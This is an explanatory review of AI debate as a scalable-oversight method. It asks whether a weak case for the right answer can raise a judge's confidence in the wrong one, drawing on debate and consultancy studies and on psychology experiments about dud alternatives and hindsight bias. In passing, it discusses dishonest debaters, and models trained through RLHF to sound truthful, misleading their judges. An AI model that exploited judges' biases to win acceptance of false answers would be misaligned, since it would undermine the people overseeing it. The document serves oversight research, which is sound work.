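# When weak counterarguments in AI debate make judges more confident in the wrong answer

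## AI debate, consultancy and what it means for a counterargument to backfire

AI debate is a procedure for getting true answers from AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI. Existing methods rely on people to rate a system's output, which can fail when the task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. In a debate, the systems help the judge because each gains by exposing flaws in the other's answer.

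How much a debate helps the judge depends on the quality of the arguments. Sometimes the debater on the right side argues poorly, and the judge reads a decent case for the wrong answer next to a weak case for the right one. Some psychology experiments suggest that a weak case can leave people more confident in the wrong answer than if nobody had argued against it. It is much less clear whether this happens in AI debate, partly because the usual experiments do not make the comparison that would show it.

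### The debate game

In the simplest version of the game, both systems see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The systems learn by playing against copies of themselves, as Go programs do. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the opening answer.

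Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion flips with each statement. If Bob had not known about the expedited service, the judge would have chosen Alaska.

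The theoretical case for debate sets this problem aside. Replace the human judge with a simple algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time does not explode as the question gets longer. In a debate of two statements on a question q, Alice wins if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

that is, if there is some statement x that convinces the judge whatever Bob says in reply, y. As the number of statements grows, the judge can settle harder and harder questions, up to every problem in the class PSPACE (those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory). Without debaters, the same judge could check only the much smaller class of answers that come with a short proof. But the theorem assumes optimal play. It concerns the best reply available, and promises nothing about a debater who fails to find it.

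In practice, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and they worry particularly about judges who already believe the lie. The way an argument is presented can also sway judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) had 369 people judge written debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side's case included padding, jargon, fallacies or a strong early framing, and verdicts moved toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The manipulated side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others, so the shift was due to the manipulation rather than to which side was right.

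In the original game, Irving and colleagues let both systems choose their answers, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one debater the right answer and the other the wrong one instead. The debater with the right answer is called the honest debater, whatever it believes or intends, and it may well be defending an answer it would not have picked.

### Consultancy

Comparing debate with a procedure that has no opponent shows what the opponent contributes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a procedure, called consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and the judge asks questions and then decides. The consultant's answer is assigned at random, so it is right half the time. The paper presents consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common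 method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, and a consultant assigned the wrong answer must also try to sound truthful.

Anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In the 2024 post *Open consultancy*, Roger called consultancy "the usual baseline in debate papers". It still is. For example, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

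Several papers question consultancy as a baseline for debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think it is probably a weak one because the consultant argues for the wrong answer so often. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that beating consultancy amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that a model may argue poorly for an answer it would never endorse, and they prefer open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that a consultant whose answer is assigned by coin flip cannot reveal a more ordinary danger, that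 people defer to a system because they know it is usually right.

These are fair objections if the aim is to show that debate works, but they matter less for the question of backfire. The baseline is weak because half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer, and those consultancies show how convincing the wrong answer is to a judge when nobody opposes it.

### Failure to correct and backfire

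Suppose a judge has no idea which of two answers is right, so she starts at 50%. She reads the case for the wrong answer and becomes 70% confident in it. The answer whose probability she is rating, here the wrong one, is called the focal answer. She then reads a counterargument, which argues for the right answer. A strong counterargument might lower her confidence in the wrong answer to 40%, low enough for her to pick the right one. A weak counterargument, which she finds implausible, thin or strained, might leave her confidence at 70%, which is a failure to correct. It might also backfire by raising her confidence to 80%, making her more confident in the wrong answer than she would have been without the counterargument.

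The difference is easy to lose track of because it depends on the baseline. The table shows the change in the judge's confidence in the wrong answer, in percentage points, against three baselines, and includes a weak counterargument that helps a little.

| What she reads after the wrong side's case | Final confidence in the wrong answer | Against no arguments (50%) | Against the wrong side's case alone (70%) | Against a strong counterargument (40%) |
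|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong counterargument | 40% | −10 | −30 | 0 |
| Weak, helps a little | 60% | +10 | −10 | +20 |
| Weak, fails to correct | 70% | +20 | 0 | +30 |
| Weak, backfires | 80% | +30 | +10 | +40 |

Only a comparison with the wrong side's case alone correctly shows whether each weak counterargument helped, did nothing or backfired. Compared with no arguments, the one that did nothing seems to have added 20 points to judges' confidence in the wrong answer, but the wrong side's case added all 20. Compared with a strong counterargument, it seems to have added 30, but that figure measures what a better debater would have achieved. Even the one that helped looks harmful in both comparisons. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), for instance, reports how judges do with no arguments and with weaker and stronger debaters.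 Both are sensible things to measure, but neither can show whether a counterargument backfired.

### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer, would not show the backfire in this example, because she picks the wrong answer whether her confidence in it is 70% or 80%. It shows backfire only when a judge's confidence in the wrong answer crosses 50%, say from 45% to 55%. Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, which is why Elasky and colleagues separately report the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct.

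Measuring judges' confidence does reveal the change. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked judges for a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 both before and after the arguments, which helps separate the arguments' effect from the judges' prior beliefs.

It may seem pedantic to care about ten points that leave the verdict where it was. In training they count. When Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters, they rewarded each speech by the confidence they expected the judge to have in that debater's side at the end. Under such a rule, backfire in the example lifts the dishonest debater's reward from 0.7 to 0.8 and cuts the honest debater's from 0.3 to 0.2. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that captures this incentive,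 the agent score difference:

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥

Here p⊤ is the judge's probability for the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p⊥ is the judge's probability for the false answer after an agent has argued for it. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, both numbers come from one transcript and add up to 1. Using natural logarithms, the example then gives about −0.85 when the judge is 70% confident in the false answer and −1.39 at 80%, so the backfire increases an advantage that lying already had.

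Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. Michael and colleagues define a perfectly calibrated judge as one who is correct X% of the time when reporting X% confidence. They measure miscalibration by grouping judgments into ten-point confidence bands and comparing confidence with accuracy in each. Rahman and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which reflects both calibration and how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones.

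A judge can be well calibrated on average even if weak counterarguments sometimes backfire. She might gain ten points of confidence whenever the opposing argument is weak. If weak arguments mostly defend wrong answers, as they probably do, her extra confidence may be justified on average. It misleads her only on questions where the weak argument was for the right answer, and a calibration score averages those questions with the rest.

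### What the nearest test can show

In AI debate, the closest thing to the right comparison is between debates in which the honest debater argued weakly and consultancies for the same wrong answer, but these differ in other ways besides the weak counterargument.

Debate and consultancy differ in how much each side can write. Michael and colleagues allowed a consultant 1,500 characters a turn and each debater 750, and Khan and colleagues allowed 300 words and 150. They chose these limits to keep the total amount of reading equal, but the wrong side therefore gets half as much space in a debate as in a consultancy. A shorter wrong case is probably less convincing, so this could mask a backfire. Also, the judge only reads in Khan and colleagues' basic debates, while in their consultancies the judge also questions the consultant, which might expose a lie or give the consultant another chance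 to persuade.

Debate also allows rebuttal, so a debater for the wrong answer can attack the honest debater's earlier arguments. If a weak counterargument backfires, the cause may be the argument itself or how the opponent uses it. Michael and colleagues also suspect that judges give little weight to a consultant's unsupported claims, so the consultant has to back them with quotations, whereas a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent cannot refute it. Judging claims this way seems reasonable when the opponent is competent, but it makes a false claim more credible when the honest debater has missed the refutation.

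Arnesen and colleagues devised a variant, double consultancy, that removes several of these differences. The judge reads speeches for both answers side by side, but neither speaker has seen the other's. Their single consultancies have no questions from the judge either. One could therefore show the judge the same speeches for a wrong answer with and without the speeches for the right answer, and look at the cases where the speeches for the right answer are weak.

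### Why weak arguments and wrong verdicts go together anyway

Even a clean procedure leaves a selection problem, because honest debaters probably argue badly more often on hard questions, where judges are more likely to go wrong anyway. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes "unfair questions", on which one side needs more complicated arguments than the other. A debater for the false answer then only has to avoid revealing the facts that the honest debater needs.

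Differences in question difficulty could make weak counterarguments appear to backfire even if they have no effect. Suppose the wrong side's case alone brings judges to 55% confidence in the wrong answer on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, and that half the questions are of each kind. Suppose also that honest debaters argue weakly only on the hard questions, and that their weak arguments don't change judges' confidence. Debates with weak counterarguments would then end at 80%, while consultancies for wrong answers would average 67.5% across all questions. A researcher who compared the two would find a 12.5-point rise that the counterarguments didn't cause. Comparing debates and consultancies on the same questions removes this particular error.

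Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. This is good evidence that better arguments would have helped, but counting what went wrong in lost debates doesn't show how sure the judges would have been if the honest debater had said nothing.

An experiment could settle whether weak counterarguments backfire by keeping the question and the wrong side's case the same and randomly assigning judges to read no counterargument, a weak one or a strong one. Psychologists have come closer to running this experiment than AI researchers have, and their work suggests three possible causes of backfire. An implausible alternative may make the answer under consideration look stronger by comparison. People who struggle to think of reasons for an alternative may infer that few exist. And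 a judge who hears a weak case may infer that the advocate had nothing better to offer, and become less confident in the advocate's answer.

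## When the alternative is implausible: baseball predictions and police line-ups

An experiment on baseball predictions is close to the one needed to settle whether weak counterarguments backfire. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) had people make a case for one team winning. Some groups then made a case for a rival, whose chances ranged from reasonable to hopeless. One group made no second case, which provides a baseline for measuring backfire. Making a case for the hopeless rival had almost no effect. Other psychologists have found that hopeless alternatives can raise confidence in quizzes, raffles and police line-ups, but those studies added extra options, and a judge in a debate usually has only two.

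### Explaining one outcome, then its opposite

People who explain how something might happen come to think it more likely, even when they know the outcome is hypothetical. Psychologists call this the explanation bias. In a 1977 experiment that Hirt and Markman describe, participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later, for example, commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. Afterwards they thought the patient more likely to do whatever they had explained. This is a bit like consultancy, where a judge hears an argument for only one answer, except that the participants wrote the argument themselves.

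The usual remedy is the consider-the-opposite technique, in which people also explain the opposite outcome. Lord, Lepper and Preston found in 1984 that telling people to consider the opposite helped, but telling them to be unbiased did not. This is encouraging for debate, because an honest debater already presents the judge with the opposite case. Hirt and Markman wanted to know why the technique works, and whether it still works when the alternative is implausible.

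### The Expos and the Marlins

They recruited 115 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about baseball and paid them $5 each. In May and June of 1993, after the season had begun, the participants spent 15 minutes reading scouting reports on the seven teams in the National League East, then one of major league baseball's four divisions. The Montreal Expos had come second the year before, and several sports magazines expected them to win the division. The Florida Marlins were playing their first season, and new teams are usually very bad.

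A control group went straight from the reports to the predictions. Everyone else first imagined that the season was over and the Expos had won the title, and wrote down evidence that might explain it. One group did this only for the Expos. The other four then did the same for a second team: the St. Louis Cardinals, the Chicago Cubs, the Marlins, or a team of their own choosing. All participants then gave the probability of an Expos title, rated their confidence in their predictions about the Expos on a scale from 0 to 13, and predicted where each team would finish. The table gives the averages, including the predicted finish of the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division at the time.

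| Teams explained | Chance of an Expos title | Confidence (0–13) | Expos' predicted finish | Phillies' predicted finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 45.85% | 8.06 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| Expos only | 68.63% | 9.53 | 1.63 | 3.16 |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45.26% | 7.76 | 3.26 | 2.00 |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51.42% | 7.98 | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64.47% | 9.24 | 2.26 | 3.26 |
| Expos, then own choice | 45.05% | 7.45 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

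People who explained how the Expos could win the title rated that outcome about 23 points more likely than the control group did, although both groups had read the same reports. When people also explained how the Cardinals could win, the whole increase disappeared, and when they also explained how the Cubs could win, most of it did. Explaining how the Marlins could win reduced it by about four points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

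In this experiment, considering the Marlins, an implausible alternative, failed to correct people's judgments about the Expos, but it didn't backfire. The Marlins group was no surer than the people who explained the Expos alone, which is the comparison that matters for backfire. It gave the Expos a slightly lower chance, expressed slightly less confidence and predicted a slightly worse finish. None of these differences is statistically significant, but all are in the opposite direction from backfire. Hirt and Markman write that considering an implausible alternative "also made people feel more confident about their predictions", but they are comparing the Marlins group with the groups that explained a plausible second team.

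The experiment can't rule out a modest backfire, because each group had only about 19 people. The standard error of the difference between two groups' average probabilities is roughly 6.4 points, calculated from the reported significance tests. The true effect of explaining the Marlins could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 8 or 9.

Hirt and Markman also report a correlation of .43 between how implausible people found their second team and how likely they thought an Expos title was, after controlling for which group they were in. This is weaker evidence of backfire than it looks, because the same correlation would appear if plausible alternatives lowered belief in the Expos and implausible ones did nothing, which is roughly what the group averages show. The calculation also leaves out the people who explained the Expos alone, so it can't show whether anyone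 thought an Expos title more likely than that group did. And the measure of implausibility was the finish people predicted for the second team after explaining it, so anyone who already had the Expos in first place had to put that team lower.

### Why a plausible alternative helps

In Hirt and Markman's simulation account, people judge how likely an outcome is by imagining scenarios and noticing how easily they can reach it. Someone who has found a plausible way for the Expos to win the title tends to stop looking. If she then finds a plausible way for the Cardinals to win it too, she realizes that the season is harder to predict than she thought and starts considering other outcomes, including ones nobody asked her about. If she can't find a plausible way for the Marlins to win, she has no such reason to keep looking.

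The second explanation seems to have worked mainly by reminding people of the obvious contender, the Phillies, who went on to win the division. The best evidence is the Phillies' predicted finish. People in the Cardinals and Cubs groups never had to explain a Phillies title, yet they put the Phillies around second place, while people who explained only an Expos title put them around third. In the Marlins group, the Phillies stayed in third. Explaining a Cardinals title did not significantly improve the Cardinals' own predicted finish.

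An earlier experiment in the same paper also supports the simulation account. Hirt and Markman gave 548 students information about a football game between two fictional high schools. Some students explained a convincing win for one school and then a close win for the same school. Their predictions were no more lopsided than a control group's, even though the facts they remembered still favored that school. Explaining a second result was apparently enough to remove the bias from their predictions, although nobody had asked them to explain a win for the other school. On the simulation account, it led them to consider other outcomes on their own.

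If the simulation account is right, considering an implausible alternative should barely change people's beliefs. A backfire effect, in which they become more confident in the first outcome, needs a further explanation. Hirt and Markman suggest that people who struggle to explain an alternative may conclude that alternatives in general are unlikely, which would "maintain (if not enhance)" their belief in the first outcome. Their data show only that belief was maintained. Testing whether the struggle itself can raise confidence requires experiments that vary how hard alternatives are to generate.

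### The dud-alternative effect

In six experiments at the University of Iowa, adding implausible alternatives raised people's belief in the answer they were judging. Windschitl and Chambers (2004), in *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, asked 44 students how likely it was that a particular answer had come top in a survey. One survey had supposedly asked American children to pick their favourite dinner. Some students judged pizza's chances against hamburger alone. Others also saw eggplant parmesan and grilled fish, which the experimenters had chosen as duds, meaning options that almost nobody would take seriously. Over ten questions like this, students gave the answer they were judging an average rating of 8.55 without duds and 9.37 with them, on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 11 (extremely likely).

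This makes no sense as a matter of probability, because an extra competitor can only lower pizza's chance of winning or leave it unchanged. The effect also appeared when Windschitl and Chambers asked other students how much of an imaginary $5 they would bet on the focal answer. The average bet was $3.36 without duds and $3.77 with them, so the effect doesn't seem to be only a quirk of how people use rating scales.

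Their preferred explanation is a contrast effect. People compare the focal answer with each rival separately, and pizza beats grilled fish so easily that the case for pizza feels stronger. To test this, they asked 38 students questions such as how much a typical child likes pizza compared with all dinner foods, for which the survey's list was irrelevant. Across the survey items, ratings averaged 7.62 out of 9 when the list had included duds and 7.20 when it hadn't. The duds had made the focal answer look better in itself, as a contrast effect predicts.

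Another experiment used raffles, where the true chances are known. Suppose you hold 39 tickets and one other player holds 31. Your chance of winning is 55.7%. If two more players join with 2 and 3 tickets, it falls to 52.0%. The 41 students in this experiment nevertheless rated their chances higher in the second raffle, at 6.81 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.23 in the first. Across eight such raffles, adding players with very few tickets raised the average rating from 6.09 to 6.46. Adding players with slightly more tickets did not raise it, so an alternative has to be very weak to have this effect.

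The effect also depends on how people give their answers. When Windschitl and Chambers asked for a percentage, the survey answers averaged about 67% without duds and 69% with them, not a significant difference. In another raffle experiment, with 193 students, those who gave percentages in their own time rated their chances 3.8 points lower when duds were present, as they should. Students who had three seconds to look at each raffle and answered on a scale without numbers rated their chances 4.0 points higher. Windschitl and Krizan (2005), in *Contingent Approaches to Making Likelihood Judgments about Polychotomous Cases*, likewise found that time pressure and scales without numbers made people rely more on quick comparisons between players. Asking for a number seems to remind people that the chances have to add up to 100%.

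### Line-ups with no culprit

In a police line-up, a witness looks at a suspect standing among fillers, people the police know to be innocent. Lawyers and psychologists tend to assume that a filler who looks nothing like the culprit has no effect on the witness. Charman, Wells and Joy (2011) tested that assumption in *The Dud Effect*, which reports four studies with 665 participants. None of the line-ups contained the culprit, so anyone who picked a person out was wrong. The studies therefore measure confidence in a wrong answer, as a test of backfire should.

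In the first study, 110 students watched a 45-second video of a man planting a bomb on a roof. Half of them then saw a line-up of two innocent men who looked moderately like him. The rest saw the same two men plus four "duds" who looked nothing like him. Everyone had to pick someone. Leaving out two students who picked a dud, confidence averaged 6.6 out of 10 with the two-man line-up and 7.9 with the six-man one. This is a clear rise, and the added duds were the only difference between the line-ups.

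The effect persisted with a new video, new faces and a warning that the experimenters would ask about confidence, but it depended on how little the fillers resembled the culprit. In the fourth study, Charman and colleagues used fillers at four levels of resemblance. Only the least similar fillers, which other students had rated 1.2 out of 9 for similarity, significantly raised average confidence in the two plausible men, from 4.6 to 6.0 out of 10. Fillers rated 1.9 had no significant effect.

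Charman and colleagues think the duds work by making the plausible men look more like the culprit. When the line-up included duds, witnesses did rate both plausible men as more similar to the culprit, including the one they hadn't picked. But the researchers acknowledge that part of this rise could come from how witnesses used the scale. After seeing four men who look nothing like the culprit, a witness may change what she takes the lowest score to mean and give everyone else a higher number, without seeing them any differently. The witnesses' choices are mixed evidence. In the second study, where witnesses could say that the culprit wasn't there, the duds raised the share who picked someone from 32% to 50%, which is hard to explain by the scale. There was no such increase in the third and fourth studies. Witnesses in the second study who correctly said that the culprit wasn't there were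 also more confident when the line-up included duds. If the duds had made the innocent men look more like the culprit, these witnesses should have been less confident.

### Later replications

The effect has held up reasonably well elsewhere. *The dud-alternative effect in memory for associations* (Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and Higham, 2014) found it in a multiple-choice memory test. *The presence of irrelevant alternatives paradoxically increases confidence in perceptual decisions* (Comay, Della Bella and colleagues, 2023) found it in a task that involves hardly any reasoning. Participants looked at two or three shapes for a second, picked the largest and reported their confidence from 0% to 100%. When there was a third shape, it was so small that people chose it in only 7 of 11,751 trials. Still, 72 of the 99 participants were more confident on average when it was there, and confidence rose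 on wrong answers as well as right ones.

This result complicates the earlier finding about percentages, because Comay and colleagues found the effect even with a percentage scale. The difference may come from the questions asked. Windschitl and Chambers asked for the chance that an option was correct, whereas Comay and colleagues asked people how sure they were of a choice they had just made, which people perhaps answer more by feeling than by calculation.

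Comay and colleagues also compared explanations by fitting models to the data. In the one that fitted best, confidence is the probability of the chosen option minus the average probability of the others:

confidence = q₁ − (q₂ + q₃)/2

Suppose someone gives one shape a 60% chance of being the largest and another 40%. Her confidence score is the first shape's percentage minus the average of the others, so it is 60 − 40 = 20. Adding a third shape with no chance lowers that average to 20 and raises her score to 40. If she starts at 90% and 10%, adding the third shape raises her score only from 80 to 85. Comay and colleagues also found larger increases on harder comparisons, but a model built on the contrast explanation did not reproduce that pattern.

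Averaging also has a problem, because it predicts that adding more duds should raise confidence further, and a follow-up with 18 people found no sign of this. With so few people, though, a small increase would be easy to miss. In another task, where people decided which cloud of dots a target dot belonged to, adding an obviously irrelevant third cloud made no difference to confidence. So the dud-alternative effect is real, but it doesn't appear in every task, and psychologists disagree about its cause.

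### From seven teams to two answers

The judge in an ordinary debate knows from the start that she is choosing between two answers, say Alaska and Bali, just as she does in a consultancy. A weak counterargument gives her a poor reason for one of those answers and doesn't add a dud alternative. Both leading explanations of the dud-alternative effect require an additional rival. One is that duds lower the average strength of the alternatives, but with only one rival, the average is just that rival's strength. The other is a contrast effect, which requires an extra comparison that the favoured answer easily wins, and a weak counterargument adds no new answer to compare. The duds in the line-ups also raised confidence in both plausible men at once, which can't happen when a judge divides 100% between two answers.

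The effect might carry over to debates with more than two answers. For example, a judge might have to decide which of six suspects committed a crime, with one debater accusing the butler and others making absurd cases against the gardener and the cook. The absurd cases could make the case against the butler seem stronger than it is. With two answers, something similar could happen if people average arguments the way they may average options. A judge who has already thought of a good reason for the right answer might then think less of that answer after reading a bad argument for it. These experiments didn't test either possibility, because Windschitl and Chambers and their successors varied the number of options and gave people no arguments to read.

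The baseball experiment is closer to debate, because people made a case for one answer and then a case against it. The Marlins were also on everyone's list from the start, so explaining them added no new option, which may be why confidence didn't rise. But much of the benefit of explaining the Cardinals seems to have come from remembering the Phillies, another of the seven teams, and a judge choosing between two answers has no third contender to remember. The football experiment suggests that a second explanation can help even with only two teams, but Hirt and Markman did not test an implausible outcome there.

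They also varied how plausible the rival answer was, which is not quite the same as varying how well someone argues for it. The Marlins really were unlikely to win, so it was sensible to ignore them. The honest debater's answer is correct, but it may look as implausible as a Marlins title because she argues for it badly or because the judge knows too little to see its merits. An experiment closer to debate would have given everyone the same plausible team, perhaps the Cardinals, and varied the quality of the case for it.

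Probably the most important difference is that a judge reads the counterargument instead of writing it. The people who had to explain a Marlins title discovered how little there was to say. A judge sees only the finished argument and may not know how hard it was to produce, so any backfire that depends on feeling that difficulty should be weaker for her. But good counterarguments may also help her less than if she had thought of them herself. Hirt and Markman cite a 1994 experiment by Koehler in which people who came up with their own hypotheses considered more alternatives, and were less overconfident, than people who only evaluated hypotheses they were given. A debate judge is also evaluating hypotheses she was given, even when the honest debater argues well.

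## When alternatives are hard to think of: ten ways a war could have ended differently

The baseball experiment left open whether struggling to explain an alternative can make people more confident in the first answer. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) tested this by keeping the alternative the same and varying how many reasons people had to find for it. People who looked for ten reasons became more confident in the opposite outcome than people who looked for none, which is backfire in the strict sense. But the experiments were small, later attempts to reproduce related findings have mostly failed, and a debate judge doesn't have to find the reasons herself.

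### The British and the Gurkhas

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. The usual remedy is to think of reasons it might have gone differently.

Sanna and colleagues gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew how to fight in the mountains, while the British commanders were used to the plains. A control group read only this account. Other students also read that the British had won, or that the Gurkhas had won, and then listed either 2 or 10 ways the losing side could have won.

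In the first experiment, 56 students estimated the losing side's chance of winning. In the second, 79 students estimated the winner's chance as they would have judged it before learning the result. The second experiment also had a group who learned the result and listed nothing. This group is like a judge who has read only the wrong side's case, so comparing other students' estimates with theirs can show whether listing alternatives backfired.

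| What students did | Experiment 1: chance of the losing side winning | Experiment 2: chance of the actual winner winning |
|---|---|---|
| Did not learn the result (rated either side) | 55.2% | 48.3% |
| Learned the result, listed nothing | (no such group) | 58.2% |
| Learned the result, listed 2 ways | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| Learned the result, listed 10 ways | 24.1% | 68.0% |

In the second experiment, learning the result raised students' estimates of the winner's chance by about ten points, and looking for ten ways the other side could have won raised them by about ten more. The students were trying to give the estimate they would have made without knowing the result, which was roughly 48% judging by the control group, so those who looked for ten alternatives ended up furthest from the right answer. The first experiment's results point the same way, but they can't separate the effect of listing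 alternatives from the effect of knowing the result.

Listing two ways did not clearly reduce the bias. The average for these students was 54.3%, which is between the averages for the control group and the students who listed nothing, and not significantly different from either. Sanna and colleagues treat the similarity to the control group as a sign that listing two ways reduced the bias. Comparing these students with those who listed nothing is a better test, and that difference was only four points.

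The backfire effect is only narrowly statistically significant. Each group had about 20 students, and judging from the reported test, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 points.

### How more reasons can persuade less

Someone looking for ways the Gurkhas could have won gets two kinds of evidence. The first is the reasons they come up with. One student in the second experiment suggested that the Gurkhas could have won with more fighters, and another suggested assassinating British commanders. Each reason should make a Gurkha victory seem at least slightly more likely.

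The other evidence is how hard the reasons are to find. The first two come quickly, but by the sixth or seventh she is struggling. She may take the struggle as a sign that there aren't many ways the Gurkhas could have won, because otherwise she would be able to think of them. If this sways her more than the reasons on her list, she finishes more confident that the British would win than when she started.

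Psychologists call the felt ease or difficulty of a mental task its fluency. The ease-of-retrieval effect occurs when people judge by how easily examples come to mind rather than by the examples themselves. In the best-known demonstration, a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and others, people who had to recall 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall only 6.

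It is reasonable to treat difficulty as evidence, since finding ten ways to win a war will be hard if there are only three. But finding ten would be hard for almost any war, which is why Sanna and colleagues chose that number. On this account, the students mistook a difficulty created by the size of the request for information about the war.

The students' difficulty ratings fit this account. On a seven-point scale, the median was 6 for those who listed ten ways and 3 for those who listed two. Across the two groups, students who found the task harder also thought the actual result more likely, with a correlation of .78. However, they rated the difficulty after estimating the probability, and someone who already thinks a result was inevitable may well find the alternatives harder to imagine.

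A simpler explanation is that the students may have been unimpressed by their own weak reasons, since the tenth reason on a list is probably worse than the second. Sanna and Schwarz (2003) tried to separate these explanations in *Debiasing the hindsight bias* by using misattribution, which means leading people to blame a feeling on something irrelevant to the judgment. The events were a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election, and participants had to come up with either 4 or 12 ways the result could have gone the other way. The longer list increased hindsight bias, except when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, where the trend was in the opposite direction.

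If weak reasons had caused the backfire, blaming the difficulty on ignorance should have made no difference, because the reasons would still have been weak. The 1991 assertiveness experiment included a similar test. When people could blame their difficulty on background music, those who recalled more examples rated themselves as more assertive.

In a later experiment, Sanna and Schwarz (2004, *Integrating Temporal Biases*) asked 227 students to list 3 or 12 things that could lead them to do well or badly on their own exam. Some did this before the exam and others after learning their grades. Listing 12 ways to fail had about the same effect as listing 3 ways to succeed. A few minutes before the exam, for instance, students who had listed 12 ways to fail rated their likelihood of success at 8.0 on an eleven-point scale, compared with 7.0 for students who had listed nothing.

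The results were more mixed after the grades came out. Among students who had done badly, those who listed 12 ways they could have done well said they would have rated their chances at 5.0, while those who listed nothing said 6.6. Thinking about success had apparently made failure seem more inevitable. Among students who had done well, those who listed 12 ways they could have failed gave 9.2, slightly below the 9.5 of those who listed nothing, so listing failures didn't backfire but did little to make success seem less inevitable. Both results are weak evidence, because the groups averaged about 11 people and Sanna and Schwarz didn't test these particular differences.

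### Backfire in basketball and discredited beliefs

Researchers can make an alternative hard to think of by asking for a long list or by choosing an alternative with little to support it, as in the Marlins experiment. Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, repeated that experiment with basketball and got a different result.

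The researchers asked students who considered themselves knowledgeable about basketball to explain how the Portland Trail Blazers could win their division. Some students then explained how the Los Angeles Lakers, a strong team, could win it, and others explained how the Los Angeles Clippers could, a team the paper describes as "consistently awful". Each group had about 30 students. As expected, explaining how the Lakers could win made students less confident in Portland. But students who explained how the Clippers could win gave Portland a significantly higher chance than those who explained Portland alone.

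Hirt and colleagues say that these results "nicely replicate" the baseball experiment. They do for the plausible alternative, but in the baseball experiment, explaining how the Marlins could win the title had not raised belief in the favourite. The basketball experiment is therefore new evidence of backfire, and the two experiments together leave it uncertain how large the effect is, or even whether it exists. The students' ratings of confidence in their predictions did not differ reliably between the groups.

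In another part of the study, students named either two or eight rivals to the favourite in a football competition or a contest for the best television sitcom. Their reactions depended on a trait called need for structure, a preference for order and predictability. Students low in this trait gave the favourite a lower chance after naming two rivals than after naming eight, as the fluency account predicts. Students high in it did the opposite, apparently because they judged by the number of rivals. If difficulty affects debate judges at all, it may make some more confident in an answer and others less. This part of the study didn't compare these groups with students who named no rivals, so it can't show whether naming eight backfired or only helped less than naming two.

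Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false. *Belief Perseverance* reports two experiments on it. In the second, people who had listed many reasons for an alternative outcome clung to the reported outcome more than people who had listed only a few. They also clung to it more than a standard group that had not done the exercise, which is the right baseline for showing that the exercise backfired. In the first experiment, people listed reasons for the reported outcome itself, and those who had to list many showed no perseverance. The content of the lists does not easily explain both results, since in each case a longer list moved people away from the conclusion it supported.

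### A poor replication record

The fluency account depends on people using felt difficulty as evidence, and psychologists disagree about how often they do. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies in which people listed either few or many examples. In conditions meant to reproduce the basic effect, and where people judged the thing they had listed examples of, the average correlation between the number of examples and the judgment was .25, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation between the two groups. After correcting for the lower chance that studies finding no effect are published, they put the correlation at between .16 and .19.

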